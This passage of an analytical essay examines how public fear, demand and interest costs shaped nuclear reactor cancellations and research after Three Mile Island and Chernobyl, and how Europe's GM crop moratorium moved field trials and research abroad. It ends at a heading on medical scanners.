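Fear of enemies led governments to spend heavily on nuclear weapons and on defences against anthrax, but fear of nuclear power stations gave nobody a similar reason to build more of them. A reactor needs a large site, a licence and a loan that runs for decades, and opponents can challenge all three. By the end of 1982, American electricity companies had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the capacity they had ever ordered, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US government's Energy Information Administration. The cancellations began mainly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had forecast and borrowing had become difficult. This was years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for the cancellations.

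### How opposition makes a reactor more expensive

In the 1970s, an American utility needed federal permission to build a reactor and separate permission to run it, and state regulators did their own reviews. Opponents could object at hearings and keep protesting after construction had begun. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) describe in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* how this pressure makes it hard for regulators to commit to fixed requirements. If regulators add a requirement when a plant is half built, the builder has to change the design, and may have to redo finished work, while interest accrues on the loan.

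Local politics seems to affect construction costs a good deal. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares these costs across countries and finds that decentralised government makes nuclear and hydroelectric plants more expensive, especially in the most democratic countries. The effect on coal plants is smaller and about the same at every level of democracy. This pattern would fit local protest causing the extra cost, since people object to reactors and dams more than to most other power plants. The results for wind and solar farms are harder to explain.

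Interest is the largest hidden cost of a delay. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at the end of each year for six years and repays nothing until the plant starts selling electricity. If it owes $B$ when the plant is finished, and a licensing dispute then keeps the plant idle for $n$ years at an interest rate of $r$, the added interest is

$$B\left[(1+r)^n - 1\right]$$

For a delay of four years, this gives:

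| Interest rate | Debt if the plant opens on time | Debt after four idle years | Added interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $6.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 8% | $7.3 billion | $10.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 12% | $8.1 billion | $12.8 billion | $4.7 billion |

At 8% interest, the four-year delay adds more than a third to the debt, even though no more construction takes place. The same delay would add about $1.5 billion if it came halfway through construction, and nothing if it came before the utility had borrowed any money. Objections therefore add the most cost when they come late. The 12% row somewhat overstates the burden in the 1970s, because part of a high interest rate only makes up for inflation.

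*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study of American plants up to 1976, attributes longer construction times partly to people who intervened in licensing and partly to utilities that postponed projects because demand was weak or money was short. Even when a utility chooses to delay a project, it still pays interest on the money it has already spent.

Cheap credit makes delays less expensive, which is one reason China can build reactors that American companies can't afford. In *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, Nye credits China's progress partly to steady policy and the low cost of capital for its state-owned developers. According to Makarin and colleagues, recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. The estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

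American rules also limited how much a utility lost by cancelling a plant. Regulators usually let it recover the money from its customers over about ten years, and it could deduct the loss from its taxable income. The Energy Information Administration calculated that investors therefore bore only about a quarter to a third of the cost. Customers and taxpayers paid the rest, although they had little say in the decision to build.

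### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Warnings about nuclear power were common well before the first famous accident. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club began lobbying against it in the mid-1970s. Opposition also came from people with competing business interests. The coal industry had campaigned against federal support for reactors throughout the 1960s, and in 1970 the head of an oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. In 1976 California passed a law that blocked new reactor sites until there was a solution for nuclear waste.

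By then the industry was already in trouble. The 1973 oil embargo brought on a recession, inflation and high interest rates. By the end of September 1974, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They had cancelled 28 by the end of 1976, more than two years before Three Mile Island.

Reactors were especially vulnerable to a change in demand because utilities had to order them far ahead. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) cites figures showing that demand for large plants that run around the clock grew by 6 to 7% a year in the 1960s, then began falling by 1 to 2% a year after the oil crisis. A utility that expected 7% annual growth would plan to nearly double its capacity in ten years. If growth stopped, it would need none of the extra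 plants.

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons that utilities gave for cancelling the 100 reactors. Many gave more than one:

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) |
| Changing rules, licensing delays and uncertainty | 37 (never the only reason) |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
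| The state refused permission | 6 |

The agency compared these reasons with data for the whole industry, because managers who have lost a lot of money may not be candid about why. It found that utilities had indeed cut their demand forecasts repeatedly and that their finances had worsened. It concluded that the regulatory climate alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but could cause enough delay and expense for another problem to lead to cancellation. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, also listed slower demand first, followed by finance, regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems.

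Coal, oil and gas plants offer a rough comparison, because slower growth in demand affected them too but few people were campaigning against them as a catastrophic danger. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled 39 of these plants, totalling about 23,000 megawatts, compared with 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Nuclear power was evidently more vulnerable. Opposition may have been the reason, but reactors also cost more and took longer to build, so they were the obvious projects to drop when money ran short. Comparing the rates of cancellation would require knowing how many fossil fuel plants utilities had ordered.

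The warnings probably contributed to some of the 37 cases that involved regulation and some of the six refusals, but so did operating experience. Reactors already running had revealed many safety problems that nobody had foreseen, and regulators would have had to act on some of these even without a campaign. The early warnings probably made American reactors somewhat slower and more expensive to build, but they would very likely not have stopped the orders if demand had kept growing at 7% a year.

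Three Mile Island then made things worse for the plants still under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, issued no operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans, so some utilities had to pay interest on reactors they could not yet use. Csereklyei cites a claim that utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactors after the accident. That is hard to reconcile with the Energy Information Administration's count, in which at least 28 of the 100 cancellations up to 1982 came before the accident. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress published two years before Chernobyl, judged that no American utility would seriously consider ordering a new reactor.

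### Chernobyl and the slowdown in democracies

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. In Finland the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%.

Makarin and colleagues compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on whether they adjusted for national income or for each country's own trend. In the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the other countries it fell by at most 0.3, and in one version of the calculation it did not fall.

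These figures show a real slowdown, but they are weak evidence that Chernobyl caused it. The news reached every country, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and the accident's effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 1986. For example, oil prices collapsed that year, which made alternatives to oil less attractive.

A more serious problem is that the study counts reactors when they start operating, which can be ten years or more after a utility orders them. Csereklyei notes that construction starts worldwide had already dropped significantly from 1977. Fewer new reactors would therefore have opened in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl.

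Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. They multiply the 0.3 fall by 34 countries and 38 years, which assumes that the growth of the boom years would have continued into the 2020s. About 400 reactors operate today, so the estimate implies that there would be nearly twice as many without the accident. That is hard to believe, because the industry had already lost its largest market before Chernobyl.

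*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that longer construction delays in democracies drove the slowdown, and that the slowdown was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Old orders explain these delays less well, because plants under construction in 1986 had already survived the slump in demand. If they were then delayed, fear is a plausible cause. The link with fossil fuel could mean that coal and oil companies used the fear, or that countries with plenty of coal had less need to finish their reactors.

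#### Who made use of the fear

Makarin and colleagues looked for direct evidence that fossil fuel interests took advantage of Chernobyl. They matched US campaign donations from 381 fossil fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Politicians who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. The change was concentrated in close votes and in the 37 bills that mattered most to the industry.

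The companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, and were about 49% higher over the next decade. These percentages are uncertain. Companies that gave anything did not clearly give more, so most of the rise seems to come from companies that had previously given nothing. The evidence on votes is better, although companies may also give to politicians who are already turning against nuclear power.

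Newspapers showed a similar pattern. After Chernobyl, leading American papers increased their anti-nuclear coverage more if they had relied more on fossil fuel advertising before the accident. A paper with twice the share of such advertising had an increase about 20% larger. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident.

After Chernobyl, British Labour members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than expected from the trend among other members. The average member gave one every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The speeches increased mainly from 1987, some months after the accident, and the miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985, so defending coal jobs may have been as strong a motive as the chance to exploit public fear. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters,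 so it is hard to say whether the speeches stopped any reactor.

These findings suggest that an accident makes existing opponents more effective. They don't show how many reactors the lobbying prevented. In the United States the number may be small, since utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

#### Older reactors

Countries that stop building reactors still need electricity, so they keep old plants running. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to those in other countries. Makarin and colleagues used records of past incidents to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and design generation. They found that the predicted risk in democracies rose, relative to other countries, by about a quarter of its average level. The estimate doesn't account for differences between models of the same generation, and many plants have had safety upgrades.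 Still, public fear of accidents may have left some democracies with a smaller but more dangerous set of reactors than they would otherwise have had.

### Other comparisons between countries

Csereklyei studied the reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, which reflects decisions to build more closely than the number of operating reactors does. Three Mile Island had no significant effect on construction worldwide, but Chernobyl did. In some regions its effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Countries that were already building reactors tended to continue, and rising energy consumption encouraged construction.

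Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation, which does not fit the economic explanation well. National interest rates may not reflect what a utility paid to borrow, particularly if the state owned it or guaranteed its loans. But the result is a reason not to assume that what stopped American orders also stopped orders elsewhere.

Another study, by Fuhrmann, found that both accidents significantly reduced construction. Fuhrmann modelled whether a country built reactors rather than how much capacity it had under construction, which may explain why the two studies disagree about Three Mile Island. Both support an effect of Chernobyl, so economics alone does not explain the slowdown. Most plausibly, slower growth in demand and high borrowing costs ended the boom, mainly in the United States, and Chernobyl then prolonged the slump in countries that might have kept building.

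Governments' responses varied widely. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to give up nuclear power by 2010, but then allowed utilities to load fuel into new plants. Italy closed all four of its plants after a referendum in 1987. Finland stopped building after Chernobyl and started again in 2005.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011, in which a tsunami struck a plant in Japan, led to another round of decisions about nuclear power. Support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. Germany had decided in 2000 to close its reactors but reversed that decision shortly before the accident. After Fukushima it passed a law to close them, which restored a policy that came out of decades of opposition. Opposition in Taiwan also began long before the accident. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces it to the democracy movement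 of the 1980s and 1990s, which associated reactors with the authoritarian government that had built them. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025.

### Research money and patents

Budgets and patents measure research better than construction does. The International Energy Agency (IEA), most of whose members are rich democracies, has data on its members' public energy research budgets from 1974 onwards. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Is Out, Hydrogen Is In* (2023) summarises them in inflation-adjusted dollars. Nuclear research received nearly $8 billion a year in the mid-1970s and around $12 billion by the early 1980s. From the mid-1990s it received $4 to $5 billion a year, roughly 60% less than in the early 1980s.

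Spending on nuclear research fell by about 40% between 1974 and 2022. People often cite its share of the energy research budget, which makes the decline look worse. That share fell from 75% to 20% over the same period, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023), partly because the total budget more than doubled as governments began to pay for research on energy efficiency, renewables and hydrogen.

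Private research followed a similar path. Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, counted 7,999 reactor patents from 12 rich countries between 1974 and 2008. The vast majority of the leading applicants were companies. The study also separated public research on reactors from other nuclear research, such as work on waste. The dates help to distinguish between the possible causes:

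| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973–74 | Oil embargo; American utilities defer 70 reactors |
| 1977 | Construction starts worldwide begin a marked fall |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island |
| Early 1980s | Public nuclear research budgets peak |
| 1984 | Reactor patents peak at 371 |
| 1985 | Public research on reactors peaks at nearly $2 billion |
| 1986 | Chernobyl; oil prices collapse |
| 2003 | Public research on reactors reaches a low of $300 million |
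| 2005 | Reactor patents fall to 82 |

Fear is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Patents and public research on reactors both kept growing for five or six years after Three Mile Island. Both peaked before Chernobyl, so that accident may have deepened the decline but can't have started it. Poberegski and Gex, of Northwestern University, argue that Three Mile Island stifled nuclear research in the United States. That could be true even though the total for 12 countries kept rising.

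Oil prices explain the timing much better. Public research on all kinds of energy doubled between 1974 and 1980, when oil was expensive, then fell for more than a decade as oil became cheap. The research budget for renewable energy also peaked in the early 1980s and had fallen below $1 billion by 1986, though no accident had made people afraid of it. Nuclear research would therefore probably have shrunk in the 1980s even if no reactor had melted down.

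But oil prices don't explain why nuclear research failed to recover. When energy prices rose again after 2000, spending on renewable research grew from less than $1 billion a year to about $3 billion, while spending on nuclear research stayed far below its old peak. The obvious difference is that companies were selling many wind turbines and solar panels but hardly any reactors, at least in the countries that supply these figures.

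Berthélemy's statistical results also suggest that the market for reactors affected patenting. The study related each country's patents to its public research spending, to reactors started at home and abroad four years later, and to cancellations. A 10% rise in public research spending went with 0.7% more patents in the same year. By that estimate, the 85% cut in public research on reactors between 1985 and 2003 would directly account for only about a 13% fall in patents, but patents actually fell by nearly 80%. Construction mattered more, since a country that went from starting 1,000 megawatts of new reactors a year to none would file about a third fewer patents. Construction abroad also encouraged patents, and inventors extended about 60% of their patents to other countries, so foreign orders could partly make up for a lost home market.

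Plant cancellations were also associated with fewer patents. Berthélemy interprets this as the effect of political decisions after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but 41 of the 51 cancelled plants in the data were American, and American utilities mostly gave economic reasons for cancelling. The result is better evidence that inventors respond to lost customers than to public fear. Safety regulation had mixed effects. Countries with more inspections per reactor had more patents, perhaps because companies were looking for ways to comply, but this result was unstable when Berthélemy gave more weight to the patents that later inventors cited most.

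Government research also seems to have followed national building programmes. In 1980 the United States spent more on nuclear research than Japan and France combined, according to Third Way's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance Set to Move Ahead Without U.S.* Thirty years later it spent about a third as much as Japan and barely more than France, both of which had kept building reactors long after American orders stopped. More recently, China's share of the world's nuclear patents rose from 1.3% in 2008 to 13.4% in 2023, according to ITIF (2024), a technology policy institute in Washington. Some of the research that rich democracies gave up has therefore probably moved to China, which now builds the most reactors.

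Fear and a lack of demand for new reactors hurt construction far more than research. Even in the United States, nuclear research kept substantial public funding. From 1978 to 2018 it received 37% of federal spending on energy research, more than any other kind of energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018).

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

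Nuclear power is popular with governments again. In October 2025 the Trump administration advanced an $80 billion plan to subsidise new plants, and in March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". Carter and Larsen (2025) think in *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* that this may be the best time in decades for new American reactors. They cite growing demand for electricity, partly from data centres, and support from both parties in Congress. Some utilities are restarting reactors they had closed for losing money.

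Slower growth in electricity demand did much to end the American nuclear boom in the 1970s. Reactors are now coming back partly because demand is growing faster and partly because of worries about energy supply, especially in Europe after Russia disrupted its gas deliveries. The revival fits Csereklyei's finding that the effect of an accident can wear off within ten to thirty years, and it suggests that political opposition weakens when people badly want the electricity.

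Lost industrial capacity is harder to restore than political support. Bloomberg's *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* (2026) describes a Western industry severely weakened by decades of stagnation, and concludes that the push to revive it comes too late to stop China from overtaking it. A revival in the 2000s ran into the same difficulty. According to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*, its promoters promised that large reactors would cost $1.5 to $2 billion each and be built within 48 months. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors because of delays and cost overruns.

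Builders started work on 11 reactors in 2025, the most since 2010, according to *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, published by Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of the industry. Nine were in China and the others were in South Korea and Russia, with none in the United States or the European Union. The world had 404 operating reactors at the start of 2026, compared with a peak of 438 in 2002.

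## Genetically modified crops in Europe: research that follows the market

The effect of warnings about nuclear power is hard to separate from the effects of accidents and of slower growth in electricity demand. Genetically modified (GM) crops are an easier case, because none has caused a disaster like Chernobyl. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's DNA in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another organism. Within about three years of the first GM foods reaching European shops, supermarkets were dropping them, governments had stopped approving new ones, and companies were cancelling research.

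### How supermarkets came to drop GM food

British supermarkets began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes, and labelled as such, in 1996. According to *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits*, it competed well with ordinary paste because cheaper processing allowed a price 20% lower. Sales ended in 1999.

Public opinion had changed in the meantime. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones, and Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against them. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in an experiment. The Royal Society later judged the work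 flawed, but by then the warning had spread widely. Surveys collected in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) show that support for GM food in the European Union (EU) fell from 50% in 1996 to 39% in 1999.

Supermarkets lost almost no customers by giving in, because most early GM crops helped farmers control weeds or insects and offered shoppers no visible benefit. A chain that kept GM ingredients risked losing worried customers to a rival. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, removed them from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed in 1999. Most of these competitors later stopped using GM animal feed for most of their meat and dairy products, according to Corporate Watch, a British campaign group.

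### The halt in approvals, 1998 to 2004

The EU's last approval of a GM crop for planting before the moratorium came in October 1998. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing GM products through the food chain. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. The moratorium held because enough governments refused to approve anything, though the EU never passed a law imposing it.

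A stricter directive took effect in October 2002, but 12 of the 15 member states missed the deadline for writing it into national law, as CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reported. Two regulations on authorisation, labelling and traceability followed in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004.

EU approvals of GM crops resumed mainly for imports. By 2018 the EU had granted 99 approvals for food and 100 for animal feed. According to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024), it has authorised only one maize and one potato for planting since 1998, and the potato is no longer on sale. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban GM crops on its territory.

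### Two collapses in field trials

A GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop. Field trials are one of the later and more expensive stages, and regulators require them before approving a crop for sale. The halt did not cover trials, which national authorities could still permit. But a company that expected never to sell a crop in Europe had little reason to pay for testing it there.

| Year | Applications for GM field trials in the EU | Rules at the time |
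|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | Approvals still possible |
| 1998 | 254 | Last approval for planting before the halt |
| 2001 | 61 | Halt in force |
| 2002 | 56 | New directive takes effect |
| 2007 | 111 | Three years after the halt ended |
| 2009 | 107 | |
| 2011 | 56 | |
| 2014–18 | About 10 a year | Countries may ban planting from 2015 |

The figures for 1997, 2002 and 2007 come from the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008), and those for 2009 and 2011 from Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops. Counts differ slightly between sources, partly because some include organisms other than plants.

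European trial applications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. Many of the same companies ran trials in America, where there was no comparable drop and trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002, so something specific to Europe must have caused most of the decline.

The partial recovery after 2002 came partly from EU enlargement. Countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 submitted 31 of the 111 applications in 2007, while applications from the original 15 members rose only from 56 to about 80. Large companies submitted almost 80% of the applications in 2007, up from about 35% in 2003, while the share from universities and public institutes fell from around half to 15%. Maize accounted for 81 of the 2007 applications. WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012) reports that only ten of the 41 applications in the first five months of 2012 were for developing plants with new or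 improved traits. Most of the others were for testing plants that companies had already developed.

The location of the trials supports the idea that research followed the market. Spain is the only EU country where farmers have planted much GM maize, and it received 162 of the 431 applications made under the new directive up to 2007. France, which had been far ahead of Spain before the halt, came second with 73. But a government that favoured GM crops could also explain why both planting and research were concentrated in Spain.

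Opponents also affected research directly by destroying trial plots. National authorities surveyed for the European Commission's study reported that many trials ended early because of vandalism. Small companies and universities could least afford to guard a field or repeat a lost season. Vandals could destroy even trials of crops that nobody intended to sell.

### The survey of cancelled projects

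In 2002 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked companies and public laboratories whether they had cancelled any GM research in the previous four years. Lheureux and colleagues published the results in 2003. Of those who replied, 39% had cancelled at least one project, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003). Among private companies the figure was 61%.

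The most common reason was legal uncertainty, which about 22% of respondents named as the main one. Low public acceptance and an uncertain market came next. Up to a quarter of universities and public institutes had dropped projects, but they tended to blame a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work instead. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), which reprints a news article from *Nature Biotechnology*, suggests that political hostility to GM crops had affected how funders awarded grants.

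Laboratories often cancel projects, so the percentages are less alarming than they sound. If every project had a 10% chance of being cancelled for ordinary reasons over four years, a company with ten projects would have a 65% chance of cancelling at least one, and a university department with three would have a 27% chance. Those figures are close to the survey's results for large companies (about two thirds) and public institutes. The survey had no comparison group outside Europe, so it can't show how many of the cancellations were unusual. The answers about why projects were cancelled are more useful, although companies that wanted the halt to end had a reason to blame it.

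CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU* reported that the researchers expected trials to surge once the EU had settled its rules. Trials doubled by 2007 but stayed far below their old peak, then fell to about ten a year under rules that had been in place for a decade. This suggests that legal uncertainty was not the main obstacle. Companies now knew the procedure, but they also knew that it hardly ever led to permission to plant and that few shops would stock the product. By 2010, support for GM food had fallen to 26%.

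Concern about GM food later eased, but research did not return to Europe. The share of Europeans worried about GM ingredients fell from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019, though the true change may be smaller because the surveys used different lists of risks. It seems that once companies have moved their laboratories and governments have passed bans, research can fail to return even long after concern has eased.

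### Crops with better taste or nutrition

The halt may also have changed research outside Europe. A company in Iowa that develops a new soybean wants to sell the harvest abroad, but Europe can turn away a whole shipment because of a crop it has not approved.

Graff, Zilberman and Bennett (2009) studied crops modified to improve the product itself, for example by slowing fruit ripening or adding nutrients. They traced 558 past innovations of this kind and identified 49 more that developers expected to have ready by 2015. Progress levelled off around 1998 and then declined, according to UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*. Zilberman said the drop seemed "most closely linked" to the European halt and its effect on regulators in other countries. An industry group, the Council for Biotechnology Information, paid for part of the study.

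However, the halt cannot have started the decline. Lheureux and Menrad found that the number of trials of crops with improved quality had been falling in Europe since 1995, three years before approvals stopped, and was also falling in the United States. They attributed this to technical difficulties and to the cost of growing, storing and shipping such crops separately from ordinary ones. Soybeans with healthier oil, for example, lose their added value if they are mixed with ordinary soybeans.

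The halt could still have made recovery harder. Crops with improved quality need shoppers willing to pay extra for them, and European shoppers had become suspicious of anything labelled GM. Crops that tolerate weedkiller only need to appeal to farmers, because much of the harvest goes to animals and the EU does not require a label on meat from animals that ate GM feed. By one count, in *Genetically modified foods and human health*, about 440 of the GM plant types approved around the world tolerate weedkiller and 370 resist insects, while only about 110 have improved quality. If the warnings did help to suppress quality crops, they had little effect on the weedkiller-tolerant and insect-resistant crops that campaigners had originally objected to.

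### Mad cow disease, trade and mergers

BSE is the most obvious rival explanation for Europe's rejection of GM food. The crisis made people distrust officials who said food was safe. But trial applications kept rising through 1996 and peaked the following year, so the crisis alone did not deter companies. Europeans also continued to strongly support medical uses of genetic engineering, which the same governments regulated. BSE most likely made later warnings about food more believable. A campaign with the same arguments might have achieved much less in a country without a recent food scandal, such as the United States.

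Trade interests may also have influenced EU policy. European farmers competed with American ones, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that it had caused undue delay. But keeping out foreign crops was probably not the aim, since the EU approved many of them for animal feed. The policy suited livestock farmers, who wanted cheap soya, and supermarkets, which didn't want to stock food labelled as GM.

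Mergers explain the worldwide slowdown better than the European one. When two seed companies merge, they usually close overlapping projects. In *Transgenic Seed Platforms*, Moss (2009) describes how independent American seed companies gradually disappeared while Monsanto came to dominate the market, and asks whether that dominance was slowing innovation. Mergers could help explain why American trials fell from 1,141 in 2002 to 867 in 2007, and why so few companies worked on crops for small markets. But mergers can't explain why trials collapsed in Europe before 2002 and not in the United States, since the big companies operated in both.

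The warnings, the supermarkets' decisions and the halt all came within about two years, so the trial figures cannot show how much each contributed. They were probably also linked, since ministers would have had little reason to block approvals without public hostility, and supermarkets would have had little reason to drop a product that sold well.

### What moved abroad and what Europe lost

Farmers elsewhere took up GM crops quickly. The area planted worldwide grew from 58.7 million hectares in 2002 to 191.7 million in 2018 and 206.3 million in 2023. The largest growers were the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India. The EU had about 121,000 hectares in 2018, nearly all of them in Spain, or 0.06% of the world total.

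Some of the research moved as well. German companies such as Bayer and BASF moved their GM research centres out of the EU, according to Ricroch and colleagues, and French researchers took their trials to Britain and Argentina. France received more than 500 trial applications between 1991 and 2001 but has had no trials since 2013, even though its law does not forbid them. Italy had 272 applications in the same period, but public and private funders there gradually stopped supporting this research. In 2023 Italian politicians voted unanimously to allow trials of plants made with newer methods.

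It is harder to say how much of the lost work moved elsewhere. Europe had 193 fewer applications in 2001 than in 1998. A European application covered 2.6 years on average, while American researchers had to apply every year, so the loss corresponds to roughly 500 American applications a year. The American total ranged from about 900 to 1,140 a year around that time. Even if that entire difference of about 240 were growth caused by Europe's decline, it would replace only about half of what Europe lost. China and several South American countries were also running more trials, so the share that moved could be higher. But much of the work probably stopped, especially trials of plants suited to European farms.

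Laboratory research suffered less than field research, but European scientists seldom took their ideas as far as field trials. About 11% of European laboratory projects in 2002 aimed to make medicines or other health products in plants, but such plants accounted for less than 1% of field trials. American authorities had issued 198 permits for trials of such plants by June 2002, compared with 16 applications in the whole EU.

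Public money also shifted towards studying the risks. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* describes 50 projects from 2001 to 2010 on public concerns such as food safety and environmental effects. A count of GM research grants would include these projects, although few were meant to produce a better crop.

### Gene-edited plants and the law of 2026

Gene editing gave Europe a chance to reconsider its approach to GM crops. The best-known method, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and lets scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old GM rules applied to gene-edited plants too. Europe, including Britain, has had only about 100 field trials of gene-edited plants since 2016, according to *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), a briefing by Testbiotech, a German institute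 critical of genetic engineering. In the late 1990s the EU sometimes had more than 250 applications for GM trials in a year.

Britain loosened its own rules in 2023, after leaving the EU. The EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The new law divides plants into two groups, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains:

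- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have confirmed this, the law treats them like ordinary plants.
- NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and stay under the existing GM rules, including a risk assessment before sale.

Plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide cannot qualify for the first group, whatever the size of the change. Parliament insisted on this exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The law therefore favours the kinds of crop that fared worst after 1998. It will not apply until 2028. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that it excludes farm animals and microorganisms, and that disputes over patents and organic farming remain. Critics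 quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

Ricroch and colleagues found that every gene-edited plant in recent EU trials would fit the group that the law would regulate lightly. Laboratories may have avoided larger changes because they expected strict rules for them, or scientists may just prefer older methods for inserting whole genes.

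### The effect on what crops can do

Europe's withdrawal from GM crops did little to stop the invention of new techniques. Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, did much of the work in Austria and Sweden while the number of GM crop trials in Europe was falling sharply. CRISPR came from research on how bacteria fight viruses, and the dispute over GM food hardly affected that research.

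The range of finished crops probably did narrow. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* argues that when regulators are slow and unpredictable, companies stick to products that can sell on a huge scale. Gene-edited products that regulators do not treat as GM have more varied traits than approved GM crops, according to *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of light regulation, because many of the gene-edited products are at an early stage and some will fail before they reach farmers.

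Looser rules have not brought many gene-edited crops to market, either. Only three were on sale anywhere by 2024, ten years after plant breeders began using CRISPR. American regulators have cleared many more than farmers grow, and companies have withdrawn some of the first products, according to GMWatch's *New report highlights gap between new GMO hype and global market reality*. GMWatch campaigns against these crops, but Ricroch and colleagues, who favour them, also found few on sale. Some of the consumer crops that people expected in the 1990s would therefore have failed even if Europe had welcomed them.

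It is plausible that crops with better nutrition or taste were delayed by several years, but nobody has measured the delay. The United States is the natural comparison for Europe's own trials, but a poor one for estimating what the world lost, because American companies also planned their crops around what Europe would buy.

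## When research turns toward safer versions of a technology

When a technology is too useful to give up easily, a warning may leave the total amount of research about the same but shift it toward safer versions. Buyers start to pay for lower risk, or regulators start to require it, and inventors supply it. Hospitals could not easily give up X-rays, and few people wanted to do without a refrigerator, whereas European supermarkets could drop GM food without losing customers.

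Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019) uses the term in its title for inventions that make an accident less likely or less harmful, such as seat belts and airbags. Many of these inventions make a product worse in some other way. A speed limiter, for example, makes a motorcycle safer but less enjoyable for riders who like going fast. In AI, the nearest equivalent is spending on safety research.

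Their model shows why total research could rise or fall. Each product has a level of quality and a level of risk, and science limits which combinations are possible. When buyers become more worried, companies start some safer projects that would previously have lost money, and drop some riskier ones. If existing products are much less safe than science allows, companies have many safer projects to start, and total research will probably rise. If products are already about as safe as anyone can make them, companies will mostly drop projects, and total research will fall.

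### Medical scanners after the overdoses of 2009

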